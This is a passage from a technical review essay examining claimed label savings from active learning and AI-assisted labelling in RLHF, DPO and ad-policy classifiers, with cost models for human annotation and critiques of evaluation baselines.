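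Online DPO is also a weak baseline for testing prompt selection, because it had only two responses per prompt to choose from and no synthetic labels. Singhal and colleagues therefore ran a fairer control with Llama-3.2-1B, sending the same share of prompts to the annotator but picking them at random and changing nothing else. AERO had a higher average win rate than this control at every label count and did better overall in all three pairs of runs. If the two methods were equally good, AERO would still do better in all three pairs one time in eight. Singhal and colleagues show the size of the advantage only as a curve.

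In another experiment, a fixed share of the most disputed prompts went to the annotator. With a 15% share, the model used 10,400 labels and finished with a 66.2% win rate over its starting version. With a 65% share, it used 39,800 labels and reached 66.8%. AERO's usual setting used about 27,000 labels and finished at 63.8% to 64.6%. Each fixed share was run only once, but using nearly four times as many labels seems to have made almost no difference.

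The ensemble may have picked out the few prompts on which a real label matters, or any 10,000 labels might have been enough. A control that labeled a random 15% of prompts would distinguish these explanations, but the only random control labeled AERO's usual share, close to half.

The ensemble's confidence also didn't reliably indicate whether it was right. Singhal and colleagues checked 6,381 of its synthetic labels against the annotator's, and 76.4% matched. The annotator was a reward model that always gives the same answer to the same question, so the other 23.6% were the ensemble's errors, not label noise. Members of an ensemble can make the same mistakes, as Gleave and Irving suspected in their experiment on Reddit summaries, and AERO would then not send those prompts to the annotator.

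## What lies behind claims of tenfold to ten-thousandfold savings?

Two teams at Google have reported much larger savings than those in the experiments on reward models and DPO. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match a language model trained with ordinary RLHF on 200,000. They project a thousandfold saving at a million labels. In *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, Krause and Chang (2025) replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels on advertisements with 250 to 450 labels from experts.

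Both teams needed far fewer labels, but they changed several other things besides how they chose examples, so neither headline figure measures the saving over random sampling.

### Four ways to train on the same prompts

Asghari and colleagues started from a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model and used up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison each. The simulated annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It drew each label at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so its labels were noisy, as people's are. The win rates also come from this reward model. They are its average probability of preferring the trained model's response to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts.

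They compared four methods.

| Method | Which model writes the responses | Which pair the annotator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model, throughout | A random pair |
| Periodic RLHF | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | A random pair |
| Online RLHF | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | A random pair from 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The most uncertain pair from 16 responses |

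The tenfold saving is the gap between offline RLHF and information-directed exploration. Periodic RLHF doesn't help explain the saving, because periodic and offline RLHF are the same until the first retraining at 25,600 labels.

Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and information-directed exploration picks the pair on which an ensemble's predictions vary most, as Christiano and colleagues' rule did. The ensemble consists of 100 small networks that share one large language model. Each network's output is the sum of a part that learns from the labels and a fixed random part, which helps keep the networks different. Gleave and Irving had failed to beat random sampling on Reddit summaries, and they blamed ensemble members that were too similar.

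In an example from Asghari and colleagues, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the reward model would have learned almost nothing from a label on it. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

Only the comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration isolates the effect of selection. Both methods generate 16 responses to each prompt and update the language model in the same way. The ensemble has a slightly more complex reward model, but Asghari and colleagues report that the more complex design didn't help the other methods. Online RLHF is therefore a better control than online DPO was for AERO in Singhal and colleagues' study, where AERO's three runs took about 160 GPU hours in total and online DPO's took 67.

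### What changes when training goes online

Offline RLHF collects all its labels on the starting model's responses. If early training has already stopped the model from giving rude answers, another comparison between a rude answer and a polite one teaches it very little, but the offline labels still include such comparisons. Online RLHF collects labels on the current model's responses.

The two methods also train the language model differently. Offline RLHF updates the model once for every 64 prompts, using one random pair of responses per prompt. Online RLHF updates it at least twice for every 64 labels, and its training pairs include the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses to each prompt. The reward model scores the responses, so these extra pairs require no additional labels. Melikidze and colleagues found that training on pairs with a wide gap in quality produced much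 better language models than training on random pairs, so the extra pairs may account for a good part of the improvement.

Another difference is a small constant, ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. When the reward model compares two responses, training changes the probability of each one in proportion to

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

where p is the predicted probability that people prefer that response to the other. If p is 0.6 for one response, it is 0.4 for the other, and without the nudge the two signals are 0.1 and −0.1. With a nudge of 0.01, they become 0.11 and −0.09, so on balance the model becomes slightly more likely to write responses like its own.

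Without the nudge, online RLHF's win rate collapsed partway through training. Stopping before the collapse or lowering the learning rate avoided this, but both gave worse results than the nudge. Offline RLHF didn't use the nudge, though Asghari and colleagues kept its best checkpoint instead of its last.

Giving offline RLHF the nudge, the extra updates and the high-contrast pairs would have required no extra labels, and it would have shown how much of the gain came from collecting labels on current responses and how much from better training. In Munjal and colleagues' image experiments, better training alone cut the number of randomly sampled labels needed by a factor of more than four.

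Other studies have found that online training helps even when nobody selects the comparisons. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) tested two training algorithms on models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, using the same judge to supply preferences for online and offline training. Online training did better with both algorithms at both model sizes. According to the paper, this advantage may not hold for a project with only a fixed set of human labels, because the project would first have to train a reward model to stand in for the judge.

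Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, got the same result on Reddit summaries. They tested three model sizes (1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters) with three training algorithms, and online training with random pairs needed fewer labels than offline training in all nine combinations.

Nobody has fully explained why online training does better than offline training. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline training fails to keep the model close enough to its starting point. It cites experiments by Tang and colleagues in which neither the quality of the offline responses nor how well they covered the model's later responses convincingly explained the difference. *Humanline* (2025) notes that online training can reach better performance but takes more computation and time and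 is less stable.

### How much of the tenfold saving comes from selection?

Saving factors multiply when they refer to the same win rate:

total saving = (offline labels / online random labels) × (online random labels / selected labels)

To reach the same win rate, offline RLHF needed 200,000 labels and information-directed exploration needed about 20,000. If online RLHF with random pairs needed 40,000, online training saved a factor of 5 and pair selection a factor of about 2. If it needed 100,000, online training saved a factor of 2 and pair selection a factor of about 5.

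Asghari and colleagues plot the two online methods as curves but give no number for the gap between them. They credit both online learning and selection with "enormous gains", and say earlier active exploration methods had saved a factor of 2 to 5.

That range matches the result for SEA, which Liu and colleagues introduced and Singhal and colleagues later compared with AERO. SEA needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as online DPO with random pairs. However, SEA trains the language model on synthetic labels from its own reward models, which the random baseline didn't do. In Singhal and colleagues' main experiment, 29% of SEA's prompts got synthetic labels.

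Liu and colleagues tested the two effects separately on their smallest model. Choosing pairs actively, without synthetic labels, worked better than choosing them at random, and adding synthetic labels improved the results further. Active selection also beat random selection when both finished systems generated several responses and showed the one their reward model scored highest. So selection seems to help, but it accounts for only part of SEA's saving. Liu and colleagues report these results, too, only as curves.

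Model size may also matter. Liu and colleagues also tested Muldrew and colleagues' selection rule, which clearly reduced the number of labels needed for a model with 1 billion parameters but did almost exactly as well as random pairs for one with 6.9 billion. A version of the same rule did worse than random pairs when Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 models as annotators. Asghari and colleagues report results for only one model size, so it isn't clear whether their rule would also lose its advantage on larger models.

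The best rule seems to depend on what the labels train. Two years earlier, Dwaracherla and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, tested almost the same rule under the name infomax. It lost to double Thompson sampling, but those labels trained only a reward model. When Liu and colleagues trained the language model too, the rule beat double Thompson sampling. They attribute this partly to the small contrast between the responses that double Thompson sampling pairs. Their best rule combined the two ideas by picking one response that might be the best and then the response whose comparison with it was most uncertain.

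When all 16 responses to a question are short, many of them will say the same thing, so a random pair is often a near-duplicate. A simple control would discard near-duplicates and then choose pairs at random, which requires no estimate of uncertainty. Comparing it with the ensemble would help show whether the ensemble is necessary. If the control did nearly as well, most of the benefit of selection would come from avoiding near-duplicates.

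How much each part of the pipeline contributes may not matter much to a developer who has been using offline RLHF. Switching to the whole pipeline would save about nine labels in ten if human annotators behave like the simulated one. But a developer who already trains online would gain only what selection adds, and there is no published figure for that.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues get the thousandfold figure by extending their curves. They fit the win rate w after n labels with

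w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

The constant a is the number of labels at which the win rate is 50%, and b determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Each method has its own a and b.

To find the saving, set the two win rates equal and solve for the number of labels that offline RLHF would need. It is proportional to n^r, where r is the exponent b for information-directed exploration divided by the exponent b for offline RLHF. Dividing by n gives

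saving factor = constant × n^(r − 1)

If r is greater than 1, the saving grows without limit as the project collects more labels. The projected saving rises from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, so it grows by a factor of 100 while n grows by a factor of 50. This requires 50^(r − 1) = 100, so r is about 2.2.

The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. The table keeps the saving at 20,000 labels fixed at 10 and changes only r.

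| Ratio of exponents, r | Saving factor at 1 million labels | Offline labels needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 230 | 230 million |
| 2.0 | 500 | 500 million |
| 2.18 | 1,000 | 1 billion |
| 2.5 | 3,500 | 3.5 billion |

A 10% error in each exponent, in opposite directions, would lower the projection to about 210 or raise it to about 6,600.

The shape of the curve matters even more. Under the formula, both win rates approach 100% as the number of labels grows. With Bradley–Terry labels, the trained model's reward lead over the starting model must therefore keep growing, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of labels. Aouad and colleagues found slower growth in their own experiments, roughly in proportion to the square root of that logarithm.

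If both methods followed the slower curve, ignoring the constant in Aouad and colleagues' fit, matching n selected labels would take n^1.23 offline labels. The exponent again comes from the tenfold saving at 20,000 labels. At a million selected labels, the saving factor would be about 25. This calculation uses only one point from Asghari and colleagues' results, and their full curves may fit their own formula better, but the same tenfold saving is compatible with very different projections.

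The projection would also fail if either method's win rate levelled off. This is a realistic possibility, since Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hou and colleagues in which RLHF improved very little with much more preference data.

The projection also extends the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. It compares a million labels with a billion, but the experiments used at most 200,000. At one comparison a minute, a billion labels would take about 8,300 years of full-time work. No project will run that baseline, so nobody can check the thousandfold figure directly.

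A thousandfold saving in labels can also correspond to a fairly ordinary difference in quality. If the offline exponent were 0.1, for example, a thousand times as many labels would halve the share of comparisons the model loses, which could raise its win rate from 80% to 90%. That improvement would be valuable, and one could test it at a million labels by running online RLHF with random pairs for the same number of labels and comparing the win rates.

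### A few hundred expert labels instead of 100,000 from a crowd

The advertising claim concerns classifiers, not chatbots. Krause and Chang wanted to detect ads that break Google's policies, such as clickbait, which makes up less than 1% of the ads in live traffic. Their method works in rounds:

1. A language model reads a description of the forbidden content and labels a very large collection of ads.
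2. A clustering program groups the ads labelled clickbait and, separately, the ads labelled benign.
3. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the method finds pairs of ads that are very similar but have different labels.
4. Experts judge those ads. About 60% of their labels train the model further and the rest test it, and the next round begins.

The selected ads are close to the border between the classes, as in uncertainty sampling, but come from many different parts of it.

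Krause and Chang tested the method on an easier task and a harder one, with two small versions of Google's Gemini model. They measured success by Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between the model and the experts for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the model and an expert each flag 40% of the ads, they would agree on 52% by chance. A kappa of 0.36 then means they agree on 69% of the ads, and a kappa of 0.56 means they agree on 79%.

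| Task | Model | About 100,000 crowd labels | Selected ads with expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion parameters | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion parameters | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved considerably on both tasks. The smaller one only matched its earlier performance, but did so with a tiny fraction of the data. It performed badly with either dataset, so its size probably limited its performance more than its labels did. It might have done just as well with a few hundred crowd labels.

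Krause and Chang didn't report how the crowd-trained models performed with 1,000 or 10,000 labels. If the larger model had stopped improving after 5,000 labels, a comparison with 100,000 would overstate the saving by a factor of 20. Guo and colleagues' comparison of a tenth of UltraFeedback with the whole dataset has the same problem.

The evidence for the larger model is also weaker on the harder task, because only about 150 ads were available for testing. With that many ads, a kappa of 0.38 has a standard error of roughly 0.08, and the crowd-trained model's score is uncertain too. The difference of 0.15 is less than two standard errors, so it could be partly luck. The difference of 0.20 on the easier task is about three standard errors.

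The experts made more judgements than there were ads, because at least two of them judged each ad. Counting the test ads, they labelled about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one, which makes at least 1,300 and 800 judgements. That is still a very large reduction, by a factor of at most about 75 to 125, but smaller than the factor of 220 to 400 calculated from the training sets alone.

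### What else changed besides the choice of ads

The experts' labels were much better than the crowd's. Experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one, while crowd workers agreed with experts at only 0.59 and 0.41. More labels can average out random mistakes, but if many crowd workers misunderstand the same part of the policy, training the model on another 100,000 of their labels will reinforce that error.

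Krause and Chang say their results depend on very good labels as well as good selection. In their experience, the labels had to reach a kappa above 0.8 before a small selected set reliably beat the crowdsourced data.

The mix of classes also changed. Only about 5% of the crowd-labelled ads broke the policy, compared with about 40% of the selected ones. A model trained mostly on benign ads learns to flag very few, which greatly lowers its score when 40% of the test ads break the policy. If it flagged a quarter of those ads and no benign ones, it would agree with the experts on 70% of the test ads, but its kappa would be only 0.29, about the same as the larger model's scores after training on the crowd-labelled ads.

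Krause and Chang could have corrected this imbalance without new labels. A set of 100,000 ads with 5% positives contains about 5,000 positives. Combining these with 7,500 of the benign ads would give a set of 12,500 with 40% positives, the same share as in the experts' set. Lowering the score at which the model flags an ad might also have helped.

The test favoured the new method because the test ads came from the same selection process as the new training data. The crowd-trained models had to classify borderline ads that were probably much less common in their own training set. Borderline ads are worth testing because a classifier is most likely to fail on them, but the scores don't measure how either model would perform on ordinary traffic. A training set with 40% positives could easily make a model too quick to flag ads. If 1% of ads are clickbait, a model that wrongly flags 5% of benign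 ads produces about five false alarms for every clickbait ad.

### The missing expert labels on random ads

To measure how much selection contributed, Krause and Chang would have needed experts to label a random set of ads of the same size. The original set isn't a substitute, because crowd workers labelled it rather than experts. It may not even have been random, since its share of positives was several times higher than in live traffic.

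A random sample of ads would probably have done badly. Fewer than five of 450 ads from live traffic would be clickbait, compared with about 180 of the 450 selected ads. Finding 180 by random sampling would take at least 18,000 expert labels, 40 times as many. Targeted selection usually has this advantage when a class is rare, so it quite likely saved a substantial number of labels here.

A more demanding baseline would have experts label equal-sized random samples of the ads that the first language model classified as clickbait and those it classified as benign. This would raise the share of positives without clustering or a search for similar pairs. If this baseline performed nearly as well as the full method, most of the saving would be due to the better mix of classes and the better labels.

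Another useful test would have taken almost no extra work. Krause and Chang already had both crowd and expert labels for the selected ads, because they had compared the two to measure the quality of the crowd's work. Training one model on each set of labels would have shown how much difference the experts' judgement made when the choice of ads stayed the same.

The result is useful to Google whatever combination of factors produced the saving. Advertising policies change and new kinds of bad ad appear, and a team that can retrain a classifier with a few hundred expert labels can respond much sooner than one that has to commission 100,000.

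The "10,000x" in the title refers to production systems with larger models, not to these experiments. Krause and Chang say those systems have used up to four orders of magnitude less data while maintaining or improving quality, but they give no label counts, scores or baselines for them. Cutting 100,000 labels by that factor would leave ten, so the original production datasets were presumably much larger, and may have contained many more labels than the models needed.

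## Do fewer labels mean less human work?

Halving the number of labels halves the human work only if each label takes as long as before and the method creates no work elsewhere. Selection rules pick items that are hard for the model, and these may also be hard for people and so take longer to label. Somebody also has to tune the rule, test the finished model and decide what the annotators do while the model retrains.

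### A cost account

The full cost of training on human labels is roughly

cost = (training labels + tuning labels + test labels) × price per label + rounds × (computing + waiting) + set-up

The price of a label is the time spent making it multiplied by the annotator's wage. Waiting is the time annotators are paid for while a model retrains.

Suppose that random sampling needs N labels at a price of c each, and that a selection rule has a saving factor of s. The rule then needs N/s labels. If each selected item takes r times as long as a random one, those labels cost r × c × N/s. Let F stand for everything else that the rule adds to the bill. Selection is cheaper when

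N × c × (1 − r/s) > F

If F is zero, the saving factor in hours is s/r. A saving factor of 1.5 in labels therefore saves no hours if the selected items take 1.5 times as long to label.

If a comparison takes two minutes and an annotator costs $30 an hour, each label costs $1. Melo and colleagues' method, BAL-PM, needed about 16,000 selected comparisons to match 24,000 random ones.

| Time per selected item, compared with a random one | Cost of 16,000 selected labels | Left over to pay for F |
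|---|---|---|
| The same | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| 1.2 times as long | $19,200 | $4,800 |
| 1.5 times as long | $24,000 | Nothing |
| Twice as long | $32,000 | A loss of $8,000 |

Set-up costs about the same for a small project as for a large one. If it takes $3,000 of an engineer's time and each label costs $1, a saving factor of 1.5 pays for it only when random sampling would need more than 9,000 labels, even if selected items take no longer to label than random ones. With doctors who cost $20 per comparison, the threshold falls to 450 comparisons.

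### Do people take longer over selected items?

Burr Settles, Mark Craven and Lewis Friedland found in 2008 that annotation times varied a lot between items on some tasks, and that a rule for choosing items might do no better than random sampling if it ignored this variation. McEwen and colleagues note that the literature still treats every label as taking the same effort, although experts' budgets are in hours. Margatina and Aletras (2023), in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, cite earlier evidence that items that are hard for a classifier are often hard for people too.

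The most direct measurement comes from *dopanim* (2024), a dataset for which 20 student assistants labeled photographs of lookalike animals, such as jaguars and leopards, while software recorded how long each photograph took. The researchers then compared uncertainty sampling with random sampling on these photographs, adding 100 per round and repeating the experiment ten times. Uncertainty sampling reached higher accuracy with the same number of labels, but the photographs it chose had taken almost a second longer to label on average. An extra second per photograph would cancel a 1.1-fold saving in labels if an ordinary photograph takes ten seconds, or a 1.25-fold saving if it takes four.

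The difference can be much larger when items vary in size. Mirzaee and colleagues found that drawing a box around an object took about four seconds, plus one second to move to the next image. An image with two objects therefore takes about 9 seconds and one with 20 takes about 81, so a rule that tends to select crowded images could greatly reduce the number of images labeled without saving any time.

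Some studies convert labels into hours by assuming that the selected items take an average time to label. *RAIDAL* (2026), which selects sign-language video, reached two accuracy targets with 13.8 fewer minutes of footage than random sampling. Earlier projects had needed 40 to 80 minutes of work per minute of video, so the paper estimates a saving of 9.2 to 18.4 hours. But that saving would disappear if a method still needed 138 minutes of footage and those minutes took 10% longer than average to annotate.

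For preference labels, the relevant evidence is about how long people take to choose. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites psychological experiments in which people decided more slowly when their preference was weaker. Psychologists explain this with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. In the simplest version of the model, choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, and a decision between responses whose rewards differ by g takes, on average,

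time relative to a tie = (2/g) × tanh(g/2)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1.

| Reward gap | People who prefer the better response | Decision time relative to a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.48 |

If the typical pair in a pool has a gap of 2, picking only ties makes each decision take about 1.3 times as long. Total time rises by less because people also spend time reading. If they read for 100 seconds and then take 20 seconds to decide on a tie or 15 on the typical pair, ties take only 4% longer overall.

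The length of the responses may therefore matter more than how close they are. Muldrew and colleagues' rule favours prompts whose responses have high entropy. It estimates entropy by adding up a term for every token, so longer responses will tend to score higher unless a project corrects for length. If the selected responses average 300 words and random ones average 200, the selected ones take about 1.5 times as long to read.

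Selected items could also be quicker to label. Melikidze and colleagues' best rules paired a very good response with a very bad one, and people could probably judge such pairs faster than random ones. Their method might therefore save a larger share of hours than of labels, but they couldn't measure this because they didn't use human annotators.

### Mistakes on selected items

A hard item may also get a worse label. For *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) hired nine or ten crowd workers for each of three text-sorting tasks and had every worker label the same 3,000 texts. They then used these labels to simulate random sampling and seven other methods. The table shows how often a randomly chosen worker's label for a queried text was correct.

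| Rule | News articles | Financial complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Entropy | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Badge | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Core-set | 75% | 70% | 54% |

Labels were less accurate on all three tasks when entropy sampling chose the texts, but not when Badge chose them. Each figure averages only three runs and the runs varied a lot, so the differences of five to seven points are weak evidence at best.

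Another of their methods asked several workers to label each text. On film plots, it labelled only about 4 texts per round, compared with 20 under random sampling, and trained the most accurate model. Both methods had the same budget per round, so counting texts would show a fivefold reduction even though the amount of work hadn't changed. Studies that collect several labels per item should therefore count judgements rather than items.

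Repeat labels don't always help. On 89 of the 3,000 news articles, every worker's label differed from the dataset's. For example, nine workers labeled an article about currency traders' views of the dollar as business, but its label in the dataset was world news.

A project could send hard items to its best annotators instead of asking several people to label each one. In *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025) assume that people mislabel items more often when the model is uncertain about them. They match items to annotators to minimize the worst expected error. This needs only one label per item, but the project must already know how accurate each annotator is. If the best annotators charge more, the price per label rises.

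People don't always agree with themselves, either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Judgements of "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs where people had called one response "much better". Uncertainty sampling tends to select the kind of close pairs they left out.

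A saving factor measured with human labels already includes the effect of these mistakes, so an estimate of human work shouldn't count it again. A factor measured with a simulated annotator includes this effect only if the simulation makes mistakes on the same items as people do.

### The validation paradox

Trying several selection rules to find the best one can use more labels than that rule saves, because each rule picks different items and each trial needs its own labels. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* calls this the validation paradox. If random sampling needs 15,000 labels and each of two rules needs 10,000, running both in full could take 20,000, which is 5,000 more than random sampling.

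Researchers can avoid the paradox by reusing existing labels, as Gonsior and colleagues did to try more than 4.6 million combinations of settings. A project that is still paying for its labels can't do this, so it has to rely on the results of such experiments.

A team that has already chosen a rule may still need validation labels, which it keeps out of training and uses to choose settings such as the learning rate or to decide when to stop. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* used a validation set five times the size of the starting set. With a starting set of 50 labels, that means 250 additional labels for validation.

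*ActiveGLAE* (2023) describes three ways studies handle validation. They assume a validation set is available, set aside some of the labels collected so far, or use no validation set and fix the settings in advance. Only the third uses no labels for validation, but the fixed settings may not suit the task.

The experiments in *Train Smarter, Not Harder* (2026) collected 1,000 training labels and used validation sets of 477 to 1,596 labels. If 1,000 selected labels are as good as 1,500 random ones and both methods need the same validation set, counting the validation labels lowers the overall saving factor from 1.5 to 1.34 with the smallest set and 1.19 with the largest.

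Random sampling may not need a separate set of labels for checking the model. It can use cross-validation, which trains on nine-tenths of the labels, checks the model on the rest, and repeats this until every label has been used for checking. The comparison would then be 1,500 random labels against at least 1,477 for the selection rule, a saving of at most 23 labels.

The extra human work can be smaller. *Train Smarter, Not Harder* uses validation accuracy to decide when to switch from retraining its model to updating it, and a few dozen validation labels were enough for that. With 25 labels, though, accuracy can change only in steps of four percentage points, so the method may switch because smaller improvements don't show up.

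### Why selected data can't serve as a test set

Cross-validation works for random sampling because each part of a random sample resembles the pool, which isn't true of selected labels. Suppose 90% of a pool is easy and a model gets 5% of it wrong, while the other 10% is hard and the model gets 40% of it wrong. Its true error is 8.5%. If half of the selected items are hard, its measured error on held-out selected items will be 22.5%.

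Farquhar and colleagues' weights, which they also tried in training, can correct the estimate. In this example, giving each easy item a weight of 1.8 and each hard item a weight of 0.2 brings the estimate back to 8.5%. But the correction works only if every item in the pool had some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for items that never appear. Most rules take the items with the highest scores, so an easy item may have had no chance.

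One remedy is to choose a small share of items at random. If that share is 10%, the largest weights are about 10, so a few rarely chosen items can strongly affect the estimate. The theory also assumes that the model wasn't trained on the labels used to test it, so a project would still have to keep some labels out of training.

The simplest solution is to label a separate random test set. Measuring an accuracy of about 75% to within two percentage points takes about 1,800 labels. Adding these to BAL-PM's 16,000 lowers the saving factor from 1.5 to 1.35 if the random sample needs no separate test set because its labels can be used for cross-validation. In a project where 2,000 selected labels would replace 3,000 random ones, the test set raises the total for selection to about 3,800, more than random sampling needs. Many projects would label a test set anyway, and it then adds the same number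 of labels to both methods.

### The price of computing and waiting

Oh and colleagues timed an Nvidia H200 processor as it generated responses, selected pairs and updated the model. One cycle took 180.93 seconds with their selection rule and 8.95 seconds with random pairs. They report these times in seconds per query. A query could mean one label, but their training settings suggest that a cycle covers 64 labels. They made 625 updates with 64 pairs each and used every pair four times, which comes to 10,000 labels.

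The saving factor a rule needs to cover its computing cost depends on who supplies the labels. The table shows this break-even factor, assuming the processor costs $4 an hour, a human comparison $1 and an AI comparison $0.002.

| Labels per cycle | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.003 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.19 | 17 |

On the more likely reading, active selection adds about 0.3 cents in computing costs to a human label that costs a dollar. If so, the cost of computing is a poor reason to reject active selection when people supply the labels, but a strong one when an AI does.

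Waiting can cost much more than the processor. Ten annotators can judge 64 pairs in about 13 minutes. If they then wait three minutes for the next batch, the project pays about $15 in wages for the wait, compared with 20 cents for the processor. The rule would need a saving factor of about 1.22 to offset this cost. The annotators could start another batch while the model updates, but an older version of the model would have to choose it. Larger batches also mean fewer waits, but they removed much of the benefit of selection in Werner and colleagues' benchmark.

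More complicated selection rules make the waits longer. In Totakura and colleagues' experiments, entropy sampling took 13 to 19 seconds per round. On news articles, two methods that choose the annotator as well as the text took more than 20 minutes per round to select fewer than 20 texts.

Projects can considerably reduce the computing needed to select items. Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM on a Budget*, go through the pool in random order and accept each item with a probability equal to the model's uncertainty about it. With one simple classifier, they scored only about 137 comments to fill a batch of 25, instead of all 125,179 in the pool. The classifier reached 90% accuracy with 875 labels, compared with 2,075 for random sampling, a saving factor of 2.4. For DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, the factor was only about 1.1 to 1.25 in a single run. Another language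 model supplied all the labels, so the method saved computing and money but no annotator's time.

### What simulated annotators leave out

Most of the recent experiments on training chatbots had no human annotators either. Oh et al., Melikidze et al., Singhal et al., Lin et al., and Asghari et al. all took their labels from reward models or language models. They measured how many queries each method needed, but a reward model scores a near-tie as quickly as an easy pair, so these experiments can't show how many hours of human work a method would save.

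Margatina and Aletras discuss whether simulation makes active learning look better or worse than it would be in practice. Two features of published datasets would make simulated results too pessimistic. Researchers usually clean their datasets before publishing them, which makes the remaining examples more alike and leaves less for a selection rule to gain. Other datasets contain broken or mislabelled examples, which uncertainty rules tend to select but a real annotation team could discard.

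Simulation may overstate the benefit, too. Researchers often use the hidden labels to build a balanced starting set, which a real project couldn't do. Real data also change over time, and the labels may later be used to train a different model. Margatina and Aletras think simulation is more likely to understate the benefit, but they present this as a hypothesis.

Their argument is about how much a model learns from each label. Simulations also give every label the same labelling time, which makes selection look better than it is when the chosen items take longer to label. The same experiment could therefore understate the labels saved and overstate the hours saved.

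Totakura and colleagues tested whether the annotator matters by replacing their crowd workers with ten simple machine-learning models, which were between 56% and 83% accurate, and repeating the experiment on news articles. For most methods, accuracy stayed flat or fell as labels accumulated. ActiveLab, the best-known relabelling method, reached at most 88.3%, compared with more than 89% using human labels. Modern reward models are much better annotators than these, but the result shows that a simulated annotator can make selection look worse as well as better.

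Their human experiment still didn't measure human work, because they collected all the labels in advance and didn't record how long each one took. To measure labeling hours for preference data, researchers would need to time people on selected and random pairs, preferably mixed together so that annotators don't know which are which.

### Letting AI label most of the pool

If an AI can supply labels well enough for an experiment, a project may be tempted to use it instead of people. One compromise is to let an AI label everything and ask people to correct only the doubtful cases. *RLTHF* (2025) works this way:

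1. A general-purpose language model labels all the comparisons, following written instructions.
2. The project trains a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model's scores on its own training data indicate which labels are probably wrong.
4. People correct those labels, and the project trains the reward model again.

The paper reports quality comparable to fully human labeling with well under half the human annotation. Lester James Miranda and colleagues proposed a related approach in 2024. They trained a model to predict which comparisons would benefit most from a human label, and found that a mix of human and AI labels could train a better reward model than either kind alone.

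Unlike active learning, these methods keep the training set the same size but have people judge fewer of its items. AERO, from Singhal and colleagues, combines the two ideas.

Routing also leaves people with the hardest cases. Suppose a project has 10,000 comparisons, which would take people an average of two minutes each, or 333 hours in total. An AI labels 90% of them. The remaining 1,000 are difficult and take people four minutes each, or 67 hours in total. People then judge a tenth of the comparisons but spend a fifth of the time.

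The AI's confident labels need checking too. Nearly a quarter of the labels that AERO's ensemble supplied were wrong, and if people review only low-confidence labels, they will never see the confident mistakes. For example, if a language model rates flattering responses higher and the reward model learns to do the same from its labels, none of those labels will look suspicious.

People can find such errors only by judging a random sample of the comparisons that the AI labelled. To estimate their rate of agreement with the AI to within two percentage points, they need to make about 2,000 judgements, which adds 67 hours at two minutes each. With this check, human work falls by a factor of 2.5 instead of 5. Larger projects lose less of the reduction, because a sample of 2,000 is enough whether the AI has labelled 10,000 comparisons or a million.

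## What should a study show before it is credited with cutting the cost of oversight?

Several groups have published standards for testing active learning, most of them for image classification and one for wildlife monitoring. Much of their advice also applies to preference labels, but it is less useful for simulated annotators and rare, serious failures, which matter more in alignment.

### Standards from other fields

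Munjal and colleagues recommend comparing every method with a well-regularized random baseline, repeating the comparison with different networks, training algorithms and label budgets, and training a second network on the selected examples. They also want researchers to publish their settings and the list of examples each method selected, so that others can retrain on the same data.

Beck and colleagues want papers to report labels saved as well as accuracy. They plot the saving factor at each level of accuracy, and their best rules reached factors from 1.3 on CIFAR-100 to 4.5 on handwritten digits. (Their written definition has the ratio upside down, so a factor of 2 would come out as 0.5. A paper should spell out which number it divides by which.)

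*Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* adds a test on roll-out datasets, which play no part in designing or tuning the method. The researchers made all design and tuning choices on three versions of the CIFAR images, then tested the methods on photographs of skin lesions and traffic. On the traffic images, BALD and entropy sampling each did worse than random sampling under one kind of training, and the CIFAR results gave no sign of this. Semi-supervised training also lost most of its advantage on CIFAR. This is the most realistic of the proposed tests, because a project that adopts a published method always applies it to data that played no part in the method's development.

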